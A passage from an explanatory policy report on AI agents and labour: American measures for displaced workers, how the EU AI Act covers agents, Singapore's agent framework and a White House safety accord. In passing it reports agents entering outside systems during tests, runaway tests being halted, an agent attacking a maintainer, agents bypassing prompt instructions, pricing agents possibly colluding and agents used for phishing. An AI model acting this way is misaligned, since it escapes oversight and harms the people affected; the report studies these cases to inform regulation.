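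Connecticut's disclosure law took effect in October. California's, which the governor approved on 30 September, will apply from July 2027 to mass layoffs, relocations and terminations that AI causes. California will publish a quarterly summary and study AI's effect on hiring. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the size thresholds or penalties, so the figures will not include job cuts too small to require a notice.

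An earlier version of the Californian bill would also have required notice when AI led an employer to stop hiring for a position, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final law appears to omit this requirement. New York's legislature passed a reporting bill in June. Companies with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded companies, would have to report each year on AI's effects, including positions left unfilled, or risk fines of up to $500 a day, according to 林 (2026), in *紐約州兩項AI法案將生效 企業恐面臨生成式AI與勞工報告新規*. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

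### Replacing part of a lost wage

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a person's former wage for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). New taxes on large technology companies would pay for it. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would extend benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate rose sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

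Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay. The United States has tried it for people aged 50 or over who lost jobs to foreign trade and whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. The federal government paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. A machinist whose pay fell from $48,000 to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year. The programme stopped admitting new groups of workers in July 2022.

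Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify for the programme with workers slightly too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the economists concluded that the programme paid for itself. A Canadian randomised trial in the 1990s offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks, but the offer only slightly increased the number who did.

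Wage insurance therefore seems worth trying for displaced workers, though its effect on how quickly they find jobs is uncertain. It would suit people like the former call-centre staff who moved to lower-paid service or office jobs. But agents may take over those jobs too, and two years of payments would not help much with a second displacement. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* offers a costed think-tank proposal for protecting workers from disruption by AI, but it has not been enacted.

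Limiting payments to people displaced by AI would again raise the problem of attributing job losses to AI, and eligibility would now depend on the answer. The trade programme required officials to certify that trade had contributed to a group's job losses. Covering anyone who loses a job and takes a lower-paid one would be simpler but would cost more.

### What trials of retraining found

In the largest American trial of publicly funded retraining, researchers randomly assigned more than 30,000 jobseekers in 28 areas, starting in 2011, to different levels of help from the main federal employment programme. Individual help from staff raised earnings, but adding access to money for training brought no clear further gain within 30 months. Many people without that money found training elsewhere, so the trial compared more training with less. Thirty months may also be too short for a long course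 to raise earnings.

Programmes that train people for particular employers or industries have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of between a little over 10% and more than 30%. These programmes screened their applicants, taught skills that local employers asked for, and helped with problems such as transport. The screening makes it hard to know whether the programmes would work as well for everyone an employer lays off.

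Year Up is the most relevant example for young people. It gives 18–24-year-olds about six months of training followed by a six-month internship. In a randomised trial that enrolled some 2,500 people in 2013 and 2014, participants later earned roughly $7,000 a year more than the control group, and the gain lasted for years. The programme cost about $28,000 a person, which the extra earnings would match in four years. However, it prepared people for fields such as IT support, customer service and financial operations, which are now among the most exposed to AI. The internship may matter more than the course, because it gives beginners the practical experience that Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI is less able to replace.

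The proposed AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). An employer would have to spend about $8,300 on an employee to claim the full amount. The credit might help workers keep their jobs, but the government would also pay for training that companies would have bought anyway, and people without an employer would get nothing.

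GovAI also questions whether training schemes could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies. Year Up's results suggest this would be difficult, since a good programme needs employers to offer internships, which may become scarce just when more people need them.

### Taxing AI use

In August, Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats proposed a tax on major AI companies. Each would pay either 2% of the value of the tokens (small pieces of text or other data) its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, whichever was greater. The rates would rise if national unemployment went above 5%. The revenue would fund new jobs in areas such as housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Kelly's bill has a similar tax on AI use, as well as taxes on digital advertising and "excess profits".

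Under the House bill, the tax on tokens would be the larger one only if a company's tokens were worth more than 1.5 times its AI revenue. This could happen at a company that gives away much of its service, depending on how the government valued the free tokens.

The strongest economic objection to a tax on tokens is that taxing what businesses use in production makes the economy less productive. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government does better to leave production untaxed and tax people's incomes or spending instead. A token tax would also fall on useful work that replaces nobody, such as helping a nurse write up notes.

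One of those conditions is that the tax system is otherwise well designed, but supporters reply that the present one already favours machines. Bill Gates says it "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", as Osmonbekov reports. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that American taxes took more than 25% of the return to labour in the 2010s, but only about 5% of the return to software and equipment after the tax cuts of 2017. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning calculated that a tax of 1% to 3.7% on industrial robots could be justified because robots increase inequality. The House bill's starting rates fall in that range, though evidence about robots may not apply to language models.

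At such low rates, both the objection and the hope of saving jobs are weak. In the invented call centre, a 3% tax would raise an AI agent's cost per call from $1 to $1.03, still far below the $5 for a person, so it would hardly change an employer's decision. It would also raise little money per lost job. If the whole $5 were labour costs, social security and Medicare taxes would have brought in about 70 cents per call, compared with 3 cents from the new tax. A business that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would buy no AI service, so its use could be hard to tax.

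### A public share in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders instead wants the public to own part of the industry. His bill, introduced in June, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, payable in shares. The government would receive a 50% stake in each company and use the returns for dividends and public services such as health care. Neither his bill nor Kelly's had any co-sponsors in late September, according to Roll Call.

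Paying out 4% a year would give each American about $120 for every $1 trillion the stake was worth. A public share doesn't make each use of AI more expensive, so it avoids the main objection to a token tax. But investors may put less money into new companies if they expect the government to take half of any that succeed. Sanders's tax would happen only once, but investors would have to believe it wouldn't be repeated. The fund would also depend on AI companies making large profits. If competition kept their prices low, most of the gains would go to their customers and the dividends would be small, even if many jobs disappeared.

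Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. The fund shows that a public dividend can last for decades, but Alaska built it with income from oil the state already owned, which is politically much easier than taking half of a private company.

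### Young people whom nobody hired

Most of these proposals help people who lose a job, but the clearest evidence so far is about young people who are not hired.

| Proposal | Status, early December 2026 | Who pays | Trigger | Help for someone never hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff question | In use | Employers, in paperwork | A mass layoff | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill | Employers, in paperwork | Every quarter | Would count unfilled posts |
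| Kelly's unemployment benefits | Bill | Large technology companies | Losing a job | None |
| Kelly's paid routes into work | Bill | Large technology companies | A grant | Yes, with a place |
| Wage insurance | Trade scheme closed to new groups | Federal government | Taking a lower-paid job | None |
| House tax on AI companies | Bill | Major AI companies | Immediate; rates rise with unemployment | Possibly, through new jobs |
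| Sanders's public fund | Bill | Owners of AI companies | One-time transfer of shares | Possibly, through dividends |

American unemployment insurance requires a recent record of earnings, which a new graduate usually lacks, and wage insurance requires a former wage to compare with the new one. Wage insurance could also make things harder for beginners if it encouraged experienced workers to compete for junior jobs. Sanders's dividends might reach young people, but Roll Call describes the recipients as taxpayers, so a graduate with no income might not qualify.

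Linking help to the unemployment rate is also a poor way to reach this group, because the national rate can stay low even when junior office jobs are scarce. The House bill's taxes could stay at their lowest rates while those jobs kept disappearing, then rise in a recession unrelated to AI.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill comes closest to offering these young people a job. It would fund paid routes into work that relies on human judgment, physical presence or personal relationships. In Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, the former labour statistics commissioner Erika McEntarfer says the bill would help workers "from those just starting out to those displaced mid-career". The House bill could also create openings, but a job in construction or elder care is a big change for somebody who trained as an accountant.

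A government could also make beginners cheaper to hire. Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden roughly halved employers' payroll tax for young workers. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that this raised young people's employment by two to three percentage points. It was an expensive way to create jobs, because employers also got the tax cut for young people they would have employed anyway.

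## How the EU AI Act applies to agents

The European Union's AI Act applies when companies build, sell and start to use AI, whereas the American proposals for workers mostly respond to harm after it has happened. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, before agents built on language models were in common use. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. The Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, so regulators have to fit agents into categories that lawmakers wrote with other AI in mind.

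### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or GPT, can do many different tasks. An AI system is the product that people use. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". An agent's model and scaffold together normally make up the system.

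The Act bans a few uses of AI, including manipulation that causes significant harm and some forms of social scoring. It puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which are either safety-critical products or systems intended for one of eight sensitive areas, such as education, employment and the justice system. Its transparency rules, meant to let people know when they are dealing with AI, apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

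The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses it professionally. The company that makes the underlying model has its own duties, and one company can hold all three roles. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents.

Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely across the EU. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. Signatories must examine at least four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. By mid-2026, 24 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the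 Act, while others must show compliance another way.

### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

In June 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments approved the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Older descriptions of the Act often give the original start date, August 2026. The amendment entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

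| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
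| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment therefore did not change most transparency duties. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the delay applies to marking and not to the other duties. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* gives a later date of 2 February 2027 for making watermark detection tools work together. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

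The newest official guidance on agents is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text in July but said it would apply only once the translations were ready. By November, the Commission's web page for the document, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described it as adopted and offered it in 23 languages. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

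### An office agent that writes phishing

Suppose a software firm in Dublin sells an office agent with a browser, an email account and access to the customer's files. The agent runs on a leading model from a separate AI company. A fraudster opens an account and has the agent research people and send them deceptive emails, much as the agent in Heiding and colleagues' experiment did.

The AI company has the clearest duty to prevent scams by AI agents, if its model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Code's categories of systemic risk cover agents that carry out large-scale scams. A few dozen emails from one fraudster are probably not a systemic risk, but the safeguards a company builds against large campaigns should stop some small ones too.

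The software firm has to design the agent to disclose itself. According to the European Commission, an agent that manages correspondence or makes bookings must reveal that it is AI and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with a person, the agent should disclose itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. If the software firm complied, the fraudster's emails would carry a notice that an AI agent had sent them, which would spoil most attempts to pose as a colleague.

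But the agent has only the name its user supplied, so the disclosure could give a false identity unless the firm checks its customers' identities. The fraudster could also copy each draft and send it from another account. Under the guidelines, that isn't direct interaction with AI, because a person passes on the text. The agent's output should still carry a machine-readable mark, though a mark in a short text may not survive copying and light rewriting.

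The software firm has no general duty to prevent phishing. The Act requires providers to assess foreseeable misuse only for high-risk systems, and phishing is not on the list of high-risk uses. The firm could acquire the duty to assess misuse by marketing the same agent for recruitment, which is on the list.

A professional fraudster seems to count as a deployer, because the guidelines treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation probably applies too. But these rules add little to existing fraud law if the police can't find the fraudster.

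The Act is weakest when criminals assemble their own agents. The phishing software at TU Braunschweig ran on small open-weight models, which fall far below the threshold for systemic-risk duties. The guidelines also exempt people who publish free software components that are not themselves AI systems. A criminal who combined such parts would legally be the agent's provider and would have to make it disclose that it is an AI. The Act would not require any law-abiding company to prevent the phishing.

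### The same agent screens job applicants

A furniture retailer in Lyon now buys the agent and has it read 400 applications for a sales job and recommend ten people to interview. Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are on the high-risk list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the system still counts as high-risk when a manager makes the final choice, if the agent materially influences the decision. The retailer also can't avoid the rules by splitting the job among several small tools, according to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*.

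Who has the provider's duties depends on how the software firm described its product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent advertised for almost any office work counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

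If the agent counts as high-risk, the software firm must, among other things, manage the agent's risks throughout its life, check relevant data for bias, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. In most cases the firm assesses its own compliance before selling the agent. The retailer has lighter duties: it must follow the instructions, monitor the agent, assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants that the agent is being used, and explain the agent's role if an applicant asks about a decision that significantly affects them.

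Suppose instead that the software firm has clearly excluded recruitment everywhere and the retailer uses the agent for it anyway. The retailer then seems to have changed the agent's intended purpose, which would make it the provider of a high-risk system. Normally the original provider must help a company in this position by sharing technical documents, disclosing known weaknesses and giving it access for testing. But the amended Act waives that duty when the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be adapted for high-risk use. The retailer would then have all the duties of a high-risk provider without a right to the information it needs to meet them.

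That may be fair when a company ignores a clear warning, but it gives the hardest legal work to the business with the least technical knowledge. A small retailer may never realise that it has become a provider.

These high-risk duties don't apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the agent has to say that it is AI if it emails an applicant. If it only ranks CVs in the background, the transparency rules don't cover it, and the applicant may never learn that it was involved. European data protection and discrimination law still apply, but it is hard for applicants to complain about an agent they don't know about. Even after December 2027, most private employers won't have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, because that duty mainly covers public services, credit scoring and some insurance.

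### The same agent replaces a service team

The retailer then has the agent answer customers' questions and dismisses 30 of its 40 service staff. The agent must tell customers that it is AI unless this is so obvious that there is "almost no doubt left", according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). If the retailer kept all 40 staff and had them send AI-drafted replies, it would not need to tell customers about the AI, because the guidelines treat those customers as talking to a person.

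The Act does not help the 30 former employees. Its high-risk list covers AI that helps decide whom to dismiss, so the retailer would have duties from December 2027 if the agent ranked the staff by performance. But if the managers close most of the department because the agent can do the work, they have not used AI to make a decision about anyone. Ordinary redundancy rules still apply, as they would if the jobs had moved to another country.

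In theory, widespread job losses could count as a systemic risk, since the definition includes serious effects on society and the EU market. But job loss is not one of the Code's four compulsory topics, and the harm would have to come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. An AI company could reasonably argue that employers' decisions, rather than its model, caused the losses.

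| Use of the agent | AI company that made the model | Software firm that sells the agent | Person or business that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Make the agent disclose itself | Probably covered by the ban on harmful manipulation |
| Screening applicants | Give the software firm information about the model | High-risk duties from December 2027, unless it excluded recruitment | Oversight, monitoring and notice to applicants from December 2027 |
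| Replacing a service team | Give the software firm information about the model | Make the agent tell customers it is AI | No duty under the Act concerning the lost jobs |

The AI Act is only one of the laws that can apply to an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) sorts agents into nine kinds of deployment and matches their actions to other laws, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. These laws may help somebody who has suffered a particular injury, but not usually somebody who has lost a job to an agent.

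### Rules built around a fixed product

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents but argue that its duties suit them badly. The Act treats AI much like other products in the EU, requiring the maker to state its purpose and check it before sale. But an agent's risks depend heavily on what happens after sale. If the retailer connects its agent to a payment system in the sixth month of use, the intended purpose may still be "office work", but a mistake could now empty a bank account.

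Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Anthropic repeated its vending machine trial with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. A test in Anthropic's offices would have been a poor guide to how the system performed at the Journal.

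They also doubt that the Act's performance standards make sense for agents. High-risk systems must be accurate, but an agent that allocates scarce housing has to balance need, efficiency and local priorities, and there may be no single correct answer. The Act calls for a stop button, but they object that stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed. This criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because a stop button can still prevent further actions, as AISI found when it halted its runaway tests.

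The product approach is also less rigid than the criticism suggests. Providers of high-risk systems must keep managing risks after sale, and the Code requires AI companies to test their models with tools and scaffolds. But these companies may not know what the retailer has connected to the agent, and the retailer, which does know, has much lighter duties. Gardhouse and colleagues are right to find this worrying, because whoever chooses an agent's tools and permissions strongly affects what harm it can do.

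### The many-hands problem

When several organisations each control part of a system, perhaps none of them knows enough to prevent a failure or is fully responsible for it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. Suppose the retailer's agent emails one applicant's medical details to another. Each of the four organisations involved could plausibly blame the others, because the AI company made a model that confused two people, the software firm gave it access to every attachment, an outside developer's email tool suggested the wrong address, and the retailer turned off approval for outgoing messages.

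The developer of the email tool may have no duties under the Act, because it provides neither a model nor an AI system. If the tool is part of a high-risk system, the Act relies mainly on a contract between the developer and the system's provider. That could work for a large supplier, but it seems much less realistic for the thousands of small developers whose tools Stein counted, many of whom publish their work for free and never learn who uses it.

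The reporting rules have a similar weakness. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to the system, but in a case like this the evidence would be spread over four organisations, and the incident might go unreported because none of them had enough to establish that link. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, should pool the information companies already have to supply. That would help investigators find patterns, though it wouldn't settle who should pay.

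The matplotlib case shows how unclear the roles can be outside a company. The agent's operator seems to have been a hobbyist, and the guidelines confirm that hobbyists have no duties as deployers, even if they publish deepfakes on social media. The exclusion doesn't apply to providers, but it is hard to say whether the provider was the makers of OpenClaw or the operator, who built the agent from their free software and a commercial model. If the agent had followed the new guidance, it would have named the person it was acting for, and Shambaugh would have known whom to hold responsible.

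The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) addresses a smaller version of this problem. It explains how an AI company that follows the Code should divide four jobs among its staff: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and checking that the arrangements work. This should make it harder for the company's managers to blame one another, but it does not divide responsibility among the company, the software firm and the retailer.

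### Misuse in the Act and in the Code

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess foreseeable misuse, and it requires the systems to resist outsiders who try to manipulate them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), a short version of a longer paper, therefore slightly overstates its case in claiming that only model providers have to address misuse. The longer paper acknowledges that providers of high-risk systems must assess it too. For agents that are not high-risk, the claim is close to the truth.

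They also point out that the Act's list of attacks leaves out prompt injection, which means planting instructions where an agent will read them. The omission may not matter much, because the list includes inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, which could cover hidden instructions, and its wording doesn't exclude other attacks.

The Code is much more detailed. It requires AI companies to consider how criminals might use a model, to protect it from theft, and to leave a margin of safety in case they have underestimated the danger. Gardhouse and colleagues are mainly concerned that filters and refusals work best on a single harmful request, while an agent can cause harm through many steps that each look innocent. The fraudulent dating apps worked this way, and a company that checked every message separately could miss such a fraud even if it followed much of the Code.

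### Occasional checks and few inspectors

AI companies that follow the Code send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each new model, then update both periodically. An agent may send thousands of messages between two updates. Regulators can investigate at any time, demand documents and order a product off the market, but they first need a reason to look. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer continuing access to information about what agents do in use, which would depend partly on activity logs. That access would need strict limits, because a full log of an office agent's activity would also record its users' work and correspondence.

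In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test, and legal experts are asking how far the EU's powers reach in such cases (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market unless it takes place in real-world conditions, and it isn't clear whether that exception covers an agent that leaves its test environment by mistake. But the Act's systemic-risk duties explicitly cover risks from developing a model, so the AI Office probably has some authority even if the product rules don't apply.

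Enforcement is also split between national authorities, which generally supervise AI systems, and the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Since the June amendment, the AI Office also supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model. It would therefore supervise an agent that OpenAI builds on its own model. For the Dublin firm's agent, a national authority would supervise the product and the AI Office the model, so one failure could involve two regulators with different documentation.

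The AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but only some of them work on safety. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the office's evaluation unit in July 2026. The independent experts who led the Code's drafting had recommended 100 people for the safety unit that enforces the rules on models. If these are the same unit, it has about a third of the recommended staff.

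Pay makes the shortage hard to fix. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff, converted into dollars.

| Employer | Base salary, technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000 |

The comparison is rough, because it combines official pay scales with figures that employees reported online, and the cost of living differs between cities. Still, the AI Office's highest salary figure is below the lowest at the British institute, which is also a public body. The Commission can't match the companies' pay, but it could presumably match another government's. The AI Office also has no clear plan for getting the computing power to test advanced models, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

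Staffing matters more because the Act leaves so much to companies' judgment. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 AI uses by risk. The study dates from 2023, before lawmakers agreed on the final text, so the share may be lower now. But a company that classifies its own product has an interest in the result, so someone else has to check the doubtful cases.

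### The Commission's position

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that agents are not a separate legal category, but that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The rules for both therefore apply to agents. The Commission calls these views preliminary, says it is watching developments, and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety.

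Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in late 2025 that the Act's definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Commission has the better argument, because an output that sends an email or moves money plainly influences a virtual environment, and the definition explicitly mentions autonomy.

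This answers Lagodinsky's concern, but Gardhouse and colleagues already agree that most agents are AI systems. They object that the duties fit agents badly, and the definition can't fix that. The retailer's agent is an AI system in all three examples, but the retailer will have substantial duties only when it uses the agent for recruitment.

The guidance issued since May 2026 addresses the criticism better than the definition does. The draft on high-risk systems makes it harder for a provider to sell an agent for every purpose while accepting no responsibility. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agents that coordinate a series of linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The transparency guidelines require an agent to identify the person behind it. The article they interpret requires only that people know they are dealing with AI, so a provider could challenge the requirement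 in court.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for high-risk systems, which were due in late 2026, to explain what oversight, accuracy and data protection mean for an agent. They also want the AI Office to tell model makers how to handle harm that arises only when several agents interact. Such standards and guidance would make existing duties more workable, and the postponement to December 2027 leaves time to write them.

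Only new legislation, not standards or guidance, could create duties for people the Act doesn't cover, such as independent tool developers, or require employers to help staff whom an agent replaces. The Commission considered adding provisions on agents to the 2026 amendment but decided against it, according to Conventus Law.

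## Singapore's framework for agents and the American approach

Singapore's government, unlike the EU, has published guidance specifically about agents, but no organisation has to follow it. The United States relies mainly on promises from six large AI companies, although some members of Congress want binding rules.

### Deciding what an agent may do

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), it was the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide for businesses that use agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic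 AI* (2026), came out in May and includes changes suggested by more than 60 companies.

IMDA advises organisations to decide first whether a task suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps may do it better. The answer depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. Mistakes do more damage when an agent handles sensitive data, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. An email sent to an outsider, for example, is harder to undo than a meeting booked on the wrong day. Mistakes are more likely when a task is complex or when the agent reads web pages that strangers could have tampered with.

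The organisation then sets limits on the agent. IMDA distinguishes an agent's "action-space", what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, how far it decides the steps for itself. A café owner's agent could choose its own steps when browsing but have no way to send anything, or it could send orders but only by following a fixed procedure. This distinction is more useful than a measure of overall autonomy because the owner can adjust each separately.

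One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, a company that uses its own agent to handle requests to its IT department. The agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It isn't used for the last 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer checks a selection of the fully automated cases every two weeks.

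Sorting requests by risk is sensible, but password resets and access requests seem a strange choice for the lowest tier, because attackers often pose as employees to get a help desk to reset a password. Dayos counts these actions as fully reversible, but resetting the password again can't undo an intruder's copying of files, and two weeks is a long time to wait for a check. Dayos may verify who is asking in some other way. Its case study reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so readers can't tell how well the arrangement works.

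### Keeping people responsible

IMDA wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, but accepts that nobody can watch every step of every agent. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. To detect this, it suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to decide. The two figures need to be read together. A reviewer who approves 99% of requests may have an excellent agent, but one who also spends only three seconds on each two-page contract has probably stopped reading.

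Before deploying an agent, organisations should test whether it completes its tasks accurately, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. They should then introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it. Employees need to know what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what they are still responsible for.

In May, IMDA applied this advice to OpenClaw, the scaffold behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh. It recommended logging every action so that people can trace it, and not leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods. It also recommended enforcing human approval through software settings where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The matplotlib agent's operator did nearly the opposite, relying on a soul file and leaving the agent to run for days.

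But that operator seems to have been a hobbyist, and IMDA wrote its framework for organisations. Singapore's cyber and digital agencies addressed personal agents separately on 6 November, warning that users may be liable for what their agents do, depending on the circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act*.

When several companies are involved, IMDA tells the organisation using the agent to agree in advance with its suppliers on who is responsible for what. This is a reasonable answer to the many-hands problem for a bank, which can negotiate, but a small shop usually has to accept its supplier's terms.

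### When agents interact

The May version adds material on systems of several agents. If one agent invents an inventory figure, others can order far too much. Agents in the same company can work against each other, for example if one grants refunds to settle complaints quickly and another blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at rival companies might settle on higher prices by watching one another, without anyone telling them to collude. Testing each agent separately would not reveal these problems, and a company can rarely inspect its partners' agents.

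Nugteren's brief, *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an experiment in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they worked together, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. The brief treats this as a failure caused purely by interaction, but the experiment's title, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, indicates that it concerned people combining models on purpose. It is therefore better evidence about misuse than about accidents.

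Another study that Nugteren cites is more relevant to who should pay. When a group of agents failed at a task, advanced AI correctly identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time, and the step where things went wrong only 14.2% of the time. Human experts took more than 30 hours to label the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of them. They also had the full logs, which companies blaming one another might be reluctant to share.

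### Guidance without penalties

The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. If a shop ignores IMDA's advice and its agent harms a customer, the advice could still matter in court, because judges often consider published good practice when deciding whether a business was careless.

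Britain also relies on existing law. In March 2026 its competition regulator said that consumer law applies whether a person or an agent misleads a customer, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover. The regulator also expects businesses to tell customers about an agent if knowing might affect what they buy, and to fix a misbehaving agent quickly.

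Singapore may add firmer rules. In October, the government held that existing guidelines apply to agents but was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, 2026). Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). In November, after a member of Parliament raised the idea of a national digital identity infrastructure, the government said it was working with industry and other countries on standards for agents (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

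### Six companies' promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. The accord followed several cases in which models got into outside systems during testing.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all of them.

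The signatories set no dates in September. They agreed on the following dates in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
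| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
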